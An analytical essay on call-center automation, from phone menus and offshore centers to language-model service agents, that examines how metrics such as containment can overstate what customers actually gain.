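# Lessons from call-center automation for deploying chatbot agents

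## How companies automate customer service and measure it

Since the late twentieth century, large companies have concentrated much of their customer service, such as handling order questions, wrong bills, lost cards and complaints, in call centers, where human agents answer the phone at computer terminals. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 tutorial by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, cites an estimate of 1.55 million such workers in the United States in 1999, more than 1.4% of private-sector employment. Their salaries typically make up 60% to 70% of a center's operating costs. Automating customer service has therefore mostly meant finding ways for a contact (one call, chat or message) to end without a human agent.

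### The path of a contact

When a traveler phones an airline, for example, an interactive voice response system (IVR) answers with recorded or synthetic speech and takes input by keypad or voice. A caller who only wants to know whether a flight is on time can press 1, hear the answer and hang up. A caller who wants a person goes on to an automatic call distributor, a switch that matches callers with free human agents by language and skill. If no suitable agent is free, callers wait on hold, and some hang up. The agent talks to the customer while working in the airline's reservation system, and may spend another minute finishing the paperwork after the call.

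Some problems need more skill or authority than this first human agent has. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, describe the first person a customer meets as a gatekeeper, who diagnoses the problem and then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve harder problems. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, apply the same idea to bots. In their model, a human gatekeeper who fails to solve a problem can try again, make a "warm" transfer (stay on the line and explain the case to the specialist) or make a "cold" one (send the customer to the next queue with no explanation). The customers they surveyed preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait, but chatbots have typically managed only cold ones.

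Customer service by chat works in much the same way. Until 2024, customers of Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's main online marketplace, first met a rule-based chatbot that sorted their problem by type. If it could not help, a human worker took over, following a decision tree of set responses. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a change Alibaba made in August 2024, when it had a service bot built on a large language model take chats before they reached some of these workers. When monitoring software passed a chat to a human because the problem was beyond the bot, customers rated the service about as highly as in comparable chats that a human had handled from the start. When the software stepped in only after the customer showed frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. Part of that gap may come from the kind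 of customer or problem that produces frustration, since the researchers could match chats only on recorded characteristics.

A customer may call more than once about the same problem, either because they gave up in the queue or because they spoke to someone who didn't solve it.

### Four waves of cost-cutting

- **Phone menus, from the 1980s.** Voice-response machines existed in the 1970s but were expensive. Cheaper disk storage for recorded speech brought them into ordinary use in the following decade. By 2003, as Gans and colleagues report, customers of many banks served themselves through the menu on roughly 80% of calls.
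- **Offshoring, well established by 2003.** Telecommunications links let a company run large centers on several continents as one operation, for example in the United States, Ireland and India. A person still answered, usually for lower pay.
- **Scripted chat, mainly in the 2010s.** A scripted chatbot matches a message to a fixed list of topics and returns a prewritten answer. By 2024 chatbots of one kind or another had a part in 38% of web chats in the United States and 53% in the United Kingdom, according to *The Inner Circle Guide to Self-Service* (2024), an industry survey.
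- **Language-model agents, from about 2024.** Alibaba developed its system in May of that year.

Each wave added to the earlier ones, so a customer in 2026 can deal with a phone menu, a language-model agent and an overseas human agent during one complaint.

### What a language-model agent does differently

A scripted chatbot can reply only with sentences that someone wrote in advance. If a message fits none of its topics, the customer gets a generic reply or the list of topics again. A language-model agent writes each reply using the conversation so far, the company's instructions and any records it has looked up. It can also act by calling software tools, which are small programs that read or change a customer's account.

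*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent at Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, which handles the question "Where is my card?" One tool fetches the customer's profile and address, and another checks the card's tracking status and expected delivery date. The model compares the delivery status with the expected timeline and asks questions suited to the address, such as whether the building has a concierge. If the card is still missing, it offers a replacement and orders one with a third tool. The bank's engineers turned its written procedure for human staff into step-by-step instructions for the model. Instead of following a programmed flowchart, the model picks each step after reading the result of the last one.

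The first version of this agent could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a human. Later versions gained the tools, the procedure and a rule for handing over frustrated customers. In live tests, the best version raised the share of contacts settled without a human by 29 percentage points. Its customer score, which measures willingness to recommend the service right after the contact, rose by 37 points but remained 10 points below that of expert human agents. These are the bank's own results, and too many things changed between versions to credit the tools alone. The tools probably mattered a good deal, though, because an agent that can only search help articles cannot send a customer a card.

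The power to act also makes mistakes more serious. A scripted bot that misreads a message returns an irrelevant paragraph, whereas a language-model agent can promise something untrue in fluent prose or make the wrong change to an account. It may also repeat a tool call after a technical fault, which could send a customer two replacements for one lost card. To prevent this, Nubank's engineers build every action so that a second identical request has no further effect.

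### Why companies automate, and what customers gain

Cost is the first consideration. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2019) put the average cost of a contact at $8.01 by phone, live chat or e-mail, and about $0.10 for self-service on a website or app. Moncus (2024), in *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs*, also for Gartner, gives medians of $13.50 with human help and $1.84 without. These figures don't establish a trend, because the first pair are averages and the second are medians, but in both pairs self-service is several dollars cheaper per contact. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* describes a North American financial institution whose phone menu fulfills more than ten million requests a year, about half of its calls, and saves around $100 million, or a little under $10 a call.

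Companies also automate because demand comes in peaks. Taobao had about 38,000 service workers in 2024 and handled up to a million chats a day during big sales. If a company hires enough people for its busiest day, it pays some of them to sit idle on other days, but if it hires only enough for an ordinary day, customers wait during peaks. A bot avoids this tradeoff and also works at night. Dada and colleagues model a bot as having a fixed development cost and, once built, virtually unlimited capacity.

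That assumption fits scripted bots better than language-model agents, which incur computing costs with every reply. Gartner (2026) forecast in January that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, above the cost of many offshore human agents. The forecast relies on guesses about vendors' future prices and assumes companies will give bots harder work, so it could easily be wrong. Still, it shows that companies can't assume language-model agents will bring the same savings as phone menus.

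Customers can also benefit. A recorded status message is often the quickest way to get an answer about a power cut or a late parcel. In the Alibaba experiment, which assigned workers at random, the chats that the company judged suitable for the language-model agent became 16.8% shorter, with no significant change in how often customers came back about the same issue, but customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower. The chats that stayed entirely with human agents got slightly better ratings than before, apparently because those workers had more attention to spare. In a related theoretical result, Dada and colleagues show that adding a chatbot can make it worthwhile for a company to let its human agents work longer on each problem.

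Many customers avoid chatbots. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in early 2026 and found that 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot, but only 7% had used one in their latest service contact. Only 27% would try one again after a bad experience. In the experiments in *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, people used the bot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. A key reason was that they were reluctant to start any process whose first stage might fail and lead to a transfer.

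### The measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average handling time | (talk time + hold time + wrap-up time) ÷ contacts that human agents answer |
| Containment rate | contacts that end without reaching a human agent ÷ all contacts |
| Deflection rate | contacts that go to a website, menu or bot instead of a human agent ÷ contacts that would otherwise have gone to a human agent |
| Resolution rate | contacts in which the customer's problem was in fact solved ÷ all contacts |
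| Repeat contact rate | contacts that the same customer follows with another about the same problem, within a set period ÷ all contacts |

Managers watch average handling time because it determines how many agents they need. In an example from Gans and colleagues, 2,850 calls arrive every half hour and each takes one minute. That is enough work to keep 95 people busy without a pause. If the average call falls to 54 seconds, the number drops to about 86. But the formula gives the same staffing figure even if human agents reach 54 seconds by hurrying people off the phone.

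Deflection and containment are closely related, and the trade press often uses the words interchangeably. Deflection means moving a contact away from human agents. Its rate has to be estimated, because nobody observes how many visitors to a help page would otherwise have phoned. Containment can be read directly from the system's log, which partly explains its popularity. *Why AI Trained to Say “No” Is Failing Your Customers* (Willing, 2026), an article sponsored by the contact-center vendor Five9, quotes a Five9 executive describing the business case, in which a company that contains 100,000 inquiries a week at five euros each appears to save 26 million euros a year.

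Angselius Schönbeck, in *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?*, argues that containment was a fair proxy for efficiency when menus existed to take simple calls off human agents' hands, but that it is misleading now that bots can resolve whole cases. She goes too far in writing that it measures whether customers "gave up trying to reach a human", because it also counts callers who hear their bank balance and hang up satisfied. The log doesn't distinguish these callers from those who gave up.

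Resolution is harder to establish. Somebody has to ask the customer, listen to a sample of calls or check that a requested change, such as a new address, was really made, and vendors that charge per resolution write their own definitions. Many companies instead treat repeat contacts as a sign of failure, and the rate depends on the period they choose. Wang and colleagues count a return within seven days and get 43% of all chats, even though human agents handled nearly all of them. Angselius Schönbeck suggests 48 or 72 hours, which would catch fewer. A customer who moves from chat to phone may look like a new case if the two departments keep separate records, and a customer who gives up is never counted.

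A company can also improve one measure by letting another get worse. Gupta and colleagues point out that a bot's satisfaction score usually rises if the bot passes hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human agents. The bot then resolves a smaller share of contacts on its own.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 contacts, and 700 of them never reach a person. Of those 700 customers, 420 get their problem solved, 180 contact the company again and 100 give up.

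Containment is 700 ÷ 1,000, or 70%. The bot resolved 420 of the 1,000 contacts, or 42%. At the median costs Moncus gives, each contained contact appears to save $11.66, or about $8,200 for all 700. If the 180 people who come back all reach a human agent the second time, they reduce that saving by about $2,400. About $1,200 more of the apparent saving comes from the 100 people who got no help.

The other 300 customers reached human agents. Suppose the agents solved 90% of these cases, or 270. The company would then have resolved 690 of the 1,000 contacts overall, or 69%.

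Now the company hides the "talk to a person" option. Half of the 300 no longer find it, and the bot cannot solve their problems. Of these 150 people, 50 give up, and 100 try once more and get the bot again. For simplicity, both counts leave out return contacts from the original 180. The log now holds 1,100 contacts, of which 950 end without a person, so containment rises from 70% to 86%. The bot still solves the same 420 cases, now 38% of contacts instead of 42%. Human agents solve 135 cases instead of 270, and the company's overall resolution rate falls from 69% to 50%.

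## Phone menus and what callers got from them

By 2001 many call centers had used touch-tone menus for more than a decade, but their managers knew little about what happened to callers inside them. The standard reports gave "peg counts", the number of times callers reached each prompt, but didn't trace any one caller's path through the menu. They also counted every call that ended inside the menu as resolved, even if the caller got nothing useful.

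Around that time, a group at BBN Technologies, a research company owned by the phone company Verizon, devised an audit that followed each caller through the whole call. *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit* (Peterson and Suhm, 2005) describes it in detail. It is a patent, so it presents the method in its best light, but it also includes the calculations.

### Recording the whole call

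The auditors recorded calls from end to end, including any conversation with a human agent. They needed the conversation because it reveals why the customer called. If somebody goes around the same menu twice, gives up and asks a human agent for a balance that the menu could have read out, the menu has failed, even if a standard report shows only a transfer. The audit has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the events of each call. Software detects the caller's key presses and some of the recorded prompts, and infers the other prompts from a map of the menu. People listen to the conversation with the human agent and note its topic, the information exchanged and any further transfer.
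2. List the tasks that the menu can do. Peterson and Suhm use four kinds: identifying the caller, sending the call to the right department, giving information and completing a transaction.
3. Find the share of all calls in which the menu did each task.
4. Multiply each share by the time a human agent would need for the task, and add up the results.

As a formula:

S = (r₁ × t₁) + (r₂ × t₂) + … − (m × p)

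S is the human-agent time the menu saves on an average call. Each r is the share of calls in which the menu completed a task, and each t is the time a human agent would have spent on that task. The last term is a penalty for misrouting, where m is the share of calls the menu sends to the wrong department and p is the time the first human agent spends before noticing the error. The auditors could get the times from the recordings or, failing that, use standard figures from other call centers, which the patent describes as lower bounds.

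A cheaper version needs only a few hundred calls. In *System and method for assessing a call center*, Peterson, Suhm and colleagues describe an analyst who follows each call from beginning to end and records on a coding sheet what the caller chose and what the human agent then did.

### The same calls, counted two ways

The patent gives results for 3,636 calls to a call center it describes as hypothetical, though such unrounded figures probably come from a real audit. The menu obtained the caller's account number in 41.5% of calls, routed the caller in 14.5% and gave useful information in 3.1%.

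The phone menu took an account number in 41.5% of calls, saving a human agent 15 seconds each time, or 6.2 seconds per average call. Giving information saved 40 seconds each time, or 1.2 seconds per average call. Routing saved about six seconds, bringing the total to 13.4. Misrouting wasted 2.8 seconds per average call, equal to about a fifth of that total.

A containment report on these calls would have shown a rate of 20.7%, the share of callers who never reached a human agent. The menu fully served 2% of callers, about 73 people. The other 18.7%, about 680 people, hung up without getting anything useful, and they made up nine in ten of the "contained" callers.

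Containment also leaves out most of this menu's benefit, because it counts every call that goes on to a human agent as a failure. By the patent's time estimates, the few callers whom the menu fully served account for only about two of the 13.4 seconds saved. The rest came from calls that went on to an agent, who already had the account number on the screen or didn't have to transfer the caller.

The 2% is far below the roughly 80% at many banks, and isn't typical of phone menus in general. The mix of problems probably explains much of the difference, since a menu can easily read out a balance but usually can't easily resolve a disputed bill.

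The audit has weaknesses too. It counts the company's time but not the caller's, so a menu that takes a minute to collect an account number is still credited with saving 15 seconds. It also measures success by the point a caller reached, so someone who listened to a balance, found that it didn't answer the question and hung up would count as fully served. Later contacts from the same person would reveal the mistake, but the formula doesn't include them.

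Companies could use the same arithmetic to decide what to automate next. In another of the patent's examples, human agents deal with a new payment arrangement in 13.7% of the calls they handle, and spend about 21 seconds on it each time. Moving this task to the menu could therefore save an average of at most 2.9 seconds per call, and less if some callers refused to use it.

### Zeros, hang-ups and wrong departments

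Many callers never tried the menu. In a BBN field test with 95,904 touch-tone callers, which Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources* summarizes, 24.9% immediately pressed zero to get a person. Peterson and Suhm mention other callers who pretended to have a rotary phone, which can't send touch tones, so that the system would have to transfer them to a person.

The patent includes a diagram of the paths callers take and the number who leave at each point. In its example, which is also hypothetical, 5.4% of 4,319 callers hang up during the greeting. Another 7.2% reach a human agent from the opening menu by saying they want a new account, though some may say this only to reach a person. A second way of entering an account number receives 9.6% of all calls, but only 14% of the people who try it succeed. The rest hang up or go to a human agent. A manager who saw only the menu's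 average success rate could easily miss this bad branch.

Callers who cooperated with the menu could still end up in the wrong place. *Apparatus and method for analyzing routing of calls*, by Peterson, Godfrey and Suhm, compares the department the menu chose with the topic the caller then raised. In Peterson and Suhm's worked example, the menu sends 215 of 307 callers, or 70%, to the right place. Only 33 of the 55 callers who need one group of specialists reach it, and 32 of the 65 calls that group receives should have gone elsewhere.

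In Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, Suhm estimated that each misrouted call wastes one to three minutes, because the first human agent has to work out that the call belongs elsewhere and the caller has to wait and explain again. Suhm illustrates the cause with a customer who wants to cancel a service because it has become too expensive. The menu offers "moving" and "other" but doesn't list the customer's actual reason, so some people choose "moving" and some choose "other".

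Long phone menus are harder to use because callers hear the options one at a time and have to remember the earlier ones while judging the later ones. *Speech Comes to the Call Center*, published by Speech Technology, reports a consulting firm's study of more than 400 phone systems, which found that three options worked best and that some systems offered as many as 27.

Some callers cope with phone menus much better than others. Human Factors International also describes a 2002 experiment by Delude, in which 22 university students and 22 older people each tried one task on each of six phone systems. Of the students, 82% completed five or six tasks. Only 32% of the older group did, and half completed just one or two. Both groups had much the same problems, such as jargon and options that went by too fast, but the older participants could rarely recover after an error. The gap is too wide to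 dismiss, although the percentages are rough because only 44 people took part.

### A public list of ways out

In March 2005 Paul English, a Boston entrepreneur who had helped start the travel website Kayak, posted instructions on his blog for getting past the phone menus of about ten companies. The Seattle Times' *How to outsmart automated phone systems* (2005) traces his anger to a call in which four departments gave him contradictory answers about call forwarding.

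English's list of shortcuts covered more than 100 companies by November 2005, according to Berman's *To Vent Customer Service Frustrations, Press '1'* (2005). He found some shortcuts by trial and error and got others from readers and disgruntled employees. He moved the list to its own website, GetHuman.com, in February 2006, and by the end of that year it covered 500 companies and government agencies and drew about 10,000 visitors a day, according to The Seattle Times' *Navigating the automated-phone-system maze* (2006).

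English demonstrated the method in a radio interview, transcribed in Texas Public Radio's *Phone Guide Is a Real Customer Service* (2005). He called the bank Capital One, ignored a request for his card number and pressed zero-zero three times. He reached a man in New Delhi, who told him that customers got very upset after waiting 15 or 20 minutes. The program's staff then tried 15 other shortcuts from the list and reached a person in 56 seconds on average.

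That is a small test, but it suggests that at many companies the menu, more than a shortage of staff, kept callers from reaching a person. The shortcuts would presumably have worked less well if everyone had used them, since callers who skip the menu still join a queue. They also carried some risk. Institutional Investor's *Beating the Phone System* reprinted general tips that warn that some systems hang up on people who keep pressing zero.

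The industry's reaction was mixed. Angel.com, which sold phone menus, published a cheat sheet for businesses in November 2005. *Like a Circle in a Spiral* (Bailor, 2006) reports that it advised them to keep menus simple and not to hide the option of a human agent or make callers repeat themselves. The speech-recognition industry invited English to open its main conference the next year, though some members objected. He asked companies to tell callers how long they would wait, offer to call them back and provide an obvious way to reach a person. Opus Research's *Speechtek 2006 in Plain English* (2006) notes that companies could do all of this with existing technology. Microsoft and the speech company Nuance agreed to help write a standard.

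Opus Research also made the fair objection that getting to a person would often replace one annoyance with another. In a list of ten common frustrations that it took from Forbes.com, only two concerned automated speech technology. The others included human agents who didn't have the right answers or tried to sell something. In a reply to an industry executive, quoted by Loose Wire Blog, English granted that menus could save time on simple requests such as a flight's arrival, but he wanted callers to have the choice.

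Publicity didn't always change much. Macy's promised in 2005 to make it easier to reach a person. A year later, the Seattle Times found that callers still faced confusing options and had to give a Social Security number before they could reach a person in the credit department. Some of the old tricks for getting past the menus have since stopped working. In 2024, CX Dive described a call to an airline by a man who runs a call-center software company. Pressing zero and repeating "agent" didn't help, and he went through five or six submenus.

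### What customers thought of the menus

People who look up ways around a phone menu already dislike it, so GetHuman's traffic is weak evidence of what customers in general think. Dean (2008), in *What's wrong with IVR self-service*, questioned a quota sample split roughly equally between men and women and among three age groups (18 to 28, 29 to 48, and 49 or older). Respondents strongly preferred a human operator. They thought the menu took longer and adapted less to their needs, and they believed companies had installed it more for their own benefit than for customers. They also disliked being unable to choose between the menu and an operator at the start. Older respondents were more cynical about both the menus and the companies.

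Even so, satisfaction with phone menus depended mainly on speed, and much less on these other complaints. The resentment therefore looks less fixed than the other answers imply, since customers may forgive a quick menu even if they suspect it serves the company. Frustration with the menu also lowered people's regard for the whole company. A quota sample can't give reliable percentages for the population, and "takes longer" was an impression that nobody checked by timing calls. The link between speed and satisfaction is probably more reliable.

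Later surveys also found that few people liked phone menus. The Conversation's *Customer service on hold* reports a study of 1,321 Americans in which 90% wanted a person at the start of a service contact, and 83% had reached one by the end. Only 10% were satisfied with phone menus. The industry group Interactions paid for the survey. Speech Technology's *Forrester Research Finds Disservice in Self Service* reports a larger survey of 5,000 customers, in which 45% preferred to speak to a human agent by phone and only 2% chose an automated phone system.

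These survey answers are hard to reconcile with the banks where most callers served themselves. The phrase "customer service" may remind people of the time something went wrong rather than the many times they checked a balance. Callers may also have used the menu only because it was available. Surveys of preference can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What speech recognition changed

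Speech recognition was supposed to remove the menu tree. Callers would state their problem in their own words, and software would route them. Someone who couldn't afford their phone line would no longer have to guess whether to choose "moving" or "other".

The BBN field test put this to a fair trial. The researchers diverted a random 3,759 callers from the touch-tone menu to a system that asked them to state briefly why they were calling. Human Factors International gives the results:

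| | Touch-tone menu | Open spoken question |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who made a choice or gave a reason | 75.1% | 88.5% |
| Average time to route a call | 35.9 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| First choice correct | 70–75% (typical of well-designed menus) | 78% |

Speech more than halved the routing time, even though the system had to repeat its question more often. Many more callers also cooperated with the speech system. The gain in accuracy was modest, and the touch-tone figure is a general benchmark, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. BBN had a commercial interest in the outcome. *Speech-enabled natural language call routing* (Natarajan, Prasad and colleagues, 2002) described BBN's call-routing product the same year, and two members of the test team, Suhm and McCarthy, co-wrote it. But random assignment protects the comparison from some of the obvious biases.

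Smaller experiments were less favorable to speech. In *Choosing speech or touchtone modality for navigation* (Lai and Lee, 2002), 16 people retrieved messages by phone. Most preferred speaking, although they worked faster and succeeded more often with the keypad. *Speech versus touch*, Lee and Lai's later test with working professionals, found the keypad better for tasks with a fixed order and speech better for tasks without one. Entering an account number is a fixed sequence, so there was little reason to replace the keypad for it. Describing a problem has no fixed order, and the BBN system did well at that task.

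Even there it had limits, which Suhm described in Speech Technology. A system that had to distinguish more than 40 reasons for calling identified nearly all of the ten most common ones correctly at least half the time, but it could do very badly on rare ones. Many callers said only that they had a question about their bill. Others described a symptom without knowing its cause. A customer whose internet connection has failed may have installed something wrongly or may have an overdue account, and will say the same words in either case, so software can recognize those words perfectly and still choose the wrong department.

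A spoken system was also of little use when few callers wanted the service it offered. In 2001 a client of BBN built one for ordering telephone directories. Fewer than 1% of callers had phoned about directories, and only 0.1% of all calls reached the new system through the menus. Suhm advised the company against improving the route to it, because account balances and payments were far more common reasons to call, and making those easier to reach would save more time.

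Callers still disliked automated phone systems after speech recognition was introduced. In a survey reported by The Conversation, 69% of respondents agreed that phone systems made it hard to describe their problem, and people complained of having to repeat themselves to software that didn't understand them. The researchers asked about keypad and speech systems together, so it isn't clear how much speech systems contributed to these complaints.

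### Menus that worked

The audits also documented menus that improved. Peterson and Suhm report that a touch-tone redesign at a call center with 15 million calls a year raised the human-agent time saved from 17 to 26 seconds per call, mainly because the new menu captured more account numbers and gave more information. At 52 cents per minute of agent time, the extra nine seconds were worth more than $1 million a year. The patent's projected savings for a telecommunications company with 10 million calls a year were $1.2 million from a better touch-tone menu, which needed no new technology, and another $1 million from adding speech.

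McKinsey makes the best-known claim that companies can save money and still satisfy callers. The North American financial institution whose menu saves it about $100 million a year redesigned the system around what customers were trying to do. Containment rose by a further 2% to 5%, and caller satisfaction improved by 10% to 25% for the types of call the redesign covered. Higher containment alone could mean that more callers gave up, but that is less likely if they also became more satisfied.

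McKinsey's *Transforming interactive voice response systems in utilities* gives even larger numbers for utilities. Raising containment by 5% to 20% and the share of callers the menu identifies by 15% to 25% can cut total call-center costs by 10% to 30% within three to six months. Identifying more callers is partial automation of the kind BBN measured, since a human agent who doesn't have to establish who is calling can finish sooner.

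McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and it chose which clients to write about. It doesn't say how the financial institution measured satisfaction or whether people who hung up could answer. Still, the direction of the results is believable. Dean's respondents cared most about speed, and many of the faults McKinsey lists, such as menus written in company jargon, slow callers down without saving the company anything. McKinsey also acknowledges that many organizations track only containment, so they couldn't tell whether a redesign like this had helped callers.

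## Offshore call centers and human agents who hid where they were

Callers whose problems were too hard for a phone menu still needed to talk to a person. From the late 1990s, a growing number of companies in rich countries employed agents in India or the Philippines to take these calls.

### Why companies moved calls abroad

Companies moved call centers offshore mainly to save on wages, a call center's largest cost. *How Does Customer Service Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?* (Whitaker, Krishnan and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that companies can save 25% to 30% of total costs by outsourcing and offshoring the work. If the whole saving came from pay, payroll would fall by more than a third.

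Offshoring means moving work to another country, and outsourcing means paying another company to do it. An American company can do either without the other, for instance by opening its own center in Bangalore or by hiring a contractor in Ohio.

The shift to offshore call centers came quickly. Whitaker and colleagues tracked 150 large North American companies and business units. By 2000, 33 had sent back-office work, such as software or accounting, to offshore contractors, but none had sent them customers' calls and e-mails. By the end of 2006, 32 had, and 24 of those had started between 2002 and 2004.

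The saving from offshoring could be smaller than the wage gap. In earlier research that Whitaker and colleagues cite, workers in the United Kingdom closed ten sales a day and offshore workers closed four. At that rate, offshoring lowers the cost per sale only if an offshore worker costs less than 40% as much as a UK worker. The performance gap seems to have been smaller in technical support.

Companies could send calls abroad more easily once they had broken the work into standard steps that newcomers could follow. Training often suffered. Whitaker and colleagues describe a problem known as "replicate fade", in which a contractor's best people train at the client's headquarters, then go home and train others, who train others in turn. The workers who answer the phone may know much less about the product than the first group did, and so rely mostly on a script.

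Supervisors watched the calls closely. One told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, that workers who missed an opportunity on a call might escape a penalty but would get a reprimand. Jayanti, a worker on the night shift, said she had to be gracious, pleasant and aggressive all at once. Like other call centers, offshore centers had a staffing reason to keep calls short. Sharma, Mathur and Dhawan (2009), in *Exploring customer reactions to offshore call centers*, recommended giving offshore staff more training and more power to act. This suggests that lack of authority was a recognized weakness, but it doesn't show how much harm it did.

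### Dell's partial return from Bangalore

Dell opened a support center in Bangalore in April 2001. By November 2003 it had more than 2,000 people at support centers there and in Hyderabad, according to Rediff's *Dell denies moving Bangalore jobs to US* (2003).

That month Dell stopped sending some business customers' calls to Bangalore, after some American customers complained of thick accents and scripted responses. Associated Press' *Amid complaints, Dell will stop using Indian tech support for corporate customers* (2003) reported that centers in Texas, Idaho and Tennessee would instead take those customers' calls about Optiplex desktops and Latitude notebooks.

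Dell gave several accounts of the decision. Its spokesman Jon Weisblatt said corporate customers "didn't like the level of support they were getting", according to Computerworld's *Dell shifts some support calls to US after complaints*. But Network Computing reported that Dell declined to give a reason, and that Weisblatt called the move a "small process change" with no effect on jobs in either country. A day after the news broke, a Dell India spokesperson told reporters the company wasn't shifting the work at all. Barry French, Dell's director of public affairs, said reports of a complete withdrawal from India were "completely false", according to InternetNews' *Dell Affirms Commitment to India*.

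Most of these statements are compatible if Dell moved calls but not jobs. Existing American centers took over the two product lines, while the Bangalore center remained fully staffed and kept some consumer calls, as E-Commerce Times reported. Dell brought back much less of its call center work than people often remember. The change favored business customers, who had the most bargaining power because they brought in most of Dell's revenue, while many home users with the same complaints still reached Bangalore.

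Besides the trouble with accents, Dell's customers had difficulty reaching senior technicians who might have solved their problems faster, according to *Attaining Superior Complaint Resolution*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. This failure of escalation could happen just as easily in a domestic call center. Moving the calls offshore may have changed the accent, the script and the route to senior staff at the same time, so we can't tell from this episode which change mattered most.

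### What the satisfaction scores show

Whitaker and colleagues tested how offshoring affected customer satisfaction across many companies. They took scores from the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which interviews about 250 customers of each company every year and scores the company from 0 to 100. No law required companies to report offshoring, so the lead author went through 60,000 to 70,000 news articles and recorded what work each company had sent offshore, and where, in each year from 1998 to 2006. This gave 1,145 observations, each covering one company in one year.

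The researchers then estimated how much satisfaction rose or fell with each practice, allowing for industry, company size, market concentration and the general upward trend in scores. They also gave each company its own baseline in the model.

| Practice | Companies | Difference in satisfaction, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer contacts to an offshore contractor | 32 | −1.25 | 0.40 |
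| Customer contacts to the company's own offshore center | 4 | +0.09 | 0.90 |
| Customer contacts to a contractor in North America | 51 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| Back-office work to an offshore contractor | 89 | −0.29 | 0.26 |
| Back-office work to the company's own offshore center | 24 | +0.08 | 0.42 |

The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate, so only the first row's estimate is clearly different from zero.

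The drop of 1.25 points, against an average score of 75, may understate the effect on callers because the index covers all of a company's customers, including those who never phoned. If one customer in five had called, and only callers were affected, their scores would have fallen by about six points. The weaker result for back-office work fits this explanation, because customers don't talk to back-office staff such as payroll clerks.

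Whitaker and colleagues conclude that customers may have reacted to outsourcing rather than distance. Domestic contractors were also associated with lower scores, perhaps because their staff knew less about the client's products, while companies' own offshore centers were not.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only four companies had their own offshore centers for customer contacts, and the margin of error is wide enough that their penalty could be as large as the one for offshore contractors. The estimate for domestic contractors also depends heavily on how the data is divided. It is −0.62 for the whole period but −2.42 for 1998 to 2002 and −1.33 for 2003 to 2006. Still, the study undermines the assumption that bringing calls back to the customers' country would be enough to restore satisfaction.

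The type of business may matter too. Offshore contractors were associated with an estimated drop of 1.66 points among manufacturers and 0.60 points among service companies, though the second figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that manufacturers' customers have less patience with delay because they mostly call when a product has failed. That would fit Dell, but the margins of error for the two estimates overlap.

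Some problems remain however the data are split. A company under financial pressure might outsource its calls and lower the quality of its products in the same year, and customers would rate it lower for both reasons. News reports are also an imperfect record. India's software trade association checked them against its own knowledge for 2005, and the two agreed for 80% of companies.

### Accent, location or an unsolved problem

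CFI Group (2007), a consulting firm, surveyed customers of call centers in six industries. According to TechSpot's *Issue Resolution and Offshoring Have Major Impact on Customer Satisfaction*, human agents who spoke clearly solved 88% of customers' problems, compared with 45% for those who communicated poorly. Offshore workers got lower ratings for communication on average, but some workers in the United States also communicated poorly.

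On these figures, a large part of the dissatisfaction with offshore centers could come from problems that stayed unsolved. A caller who struggles to understand the instructions can't fix the computer, and will be unhappy whatever they think of India. But the survey can't establish how much clear speech contributed. Callers judged the worker's speech after learning whether they had got help, and those who hadn't may well have remembered the worker as harder to follow. Difficult problems also make conversations more confusing. The survey isn't fully independent of the work by Whitaker and colleagues either, since Claes Fornell founded CFI Group and co-wrote their paper.

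Some callers objected to the location itself. In one survey described in destinationCRM's *Quality Care May Not Be Enough for Offshore Contact Centers*, more than 85% of respondents said their latest call had met or exceeded expectations, yet many people disliked offshore service. Age seemed to best predict who would tolerate it. In *Offshore outsourcing of customer services*, Sharma (2012) studied American customers served by Indian workers and found that a preference for domestic products and an existing dislike of offshoring both influenced how good the service seemed to them.

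Customers who said they disliked offshoring didn't always act on it. In research cited by Whitaker and colleagues, 81% of customers disapproved of companies moving customer service offshore, but only 16% were boycotting a company over it. They also cite work by Walsh and colleagues in which customers did not automatically think a worker with an accent was less competent.

No single study separates all these causes, but they can be sorted roughly by whether moving the same job to Ohio would remove them. Resentment over lost jobs and trouble with unfamiliar accents would mostly go away. Scripted answers that don't fit the problem, poor product knowledge, and difficulty reaching anyone senior would remain. Pressure to finish calls quickly would also remain, although Whitaker and colleagues did not measure its effect.

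Problems with offshore call centers that would remain if the work moved to Ohio can also remain when software replaces the human agents. A language-model agent can speak in any accent, but the first version of Nubank's agent had no tools to act on an account, so it was in much the same position as a human agent in Bangalore with a script and no authority.

### Western names and borrowed accents

Many companies dealt with customers' dislike of offshore service by hiding that they used it. For *Who's On the Line?*, Poster (2007) interviewed more than eighty people who worked at Indian call centers and studied three centers that served American companies. She found that managers asked workers to take on a different nationality as part of the job, a practice she calls "national identity management".

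In focus groups held in Delhi in 2007 and described in *Working in Indian Call Centers*, workers said their employers gave them Western-sounding names, trained their pronunciation and taught them something of the customers' culture. Centers also used tricks to make callers think they had reached someone in the United States, according to a newspaper report summarized by Asian-Nation (2005), a website about Asian Americans.

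Hiding where they were demanded more of agents than the cheerfulness usually expected of service workers. In *Imperial Neutrality*, a researcher who took a job at an Indian call center describes co-workers who had to remove the traces of their upbringing and speech, and who felt infantilized and embarrassed while learning to do so. Sinha and Gabriel argue that standardized conversations in call centers also unsettled workers' sense of who they were. But Poster found that agents responded to their assumed nationality in a range of ways, rather than generally becoming more American. Jayanti told Knowledge at Wharton that she had become more patient with her family, that Americans were quick to praise her and that she loved the night shift.

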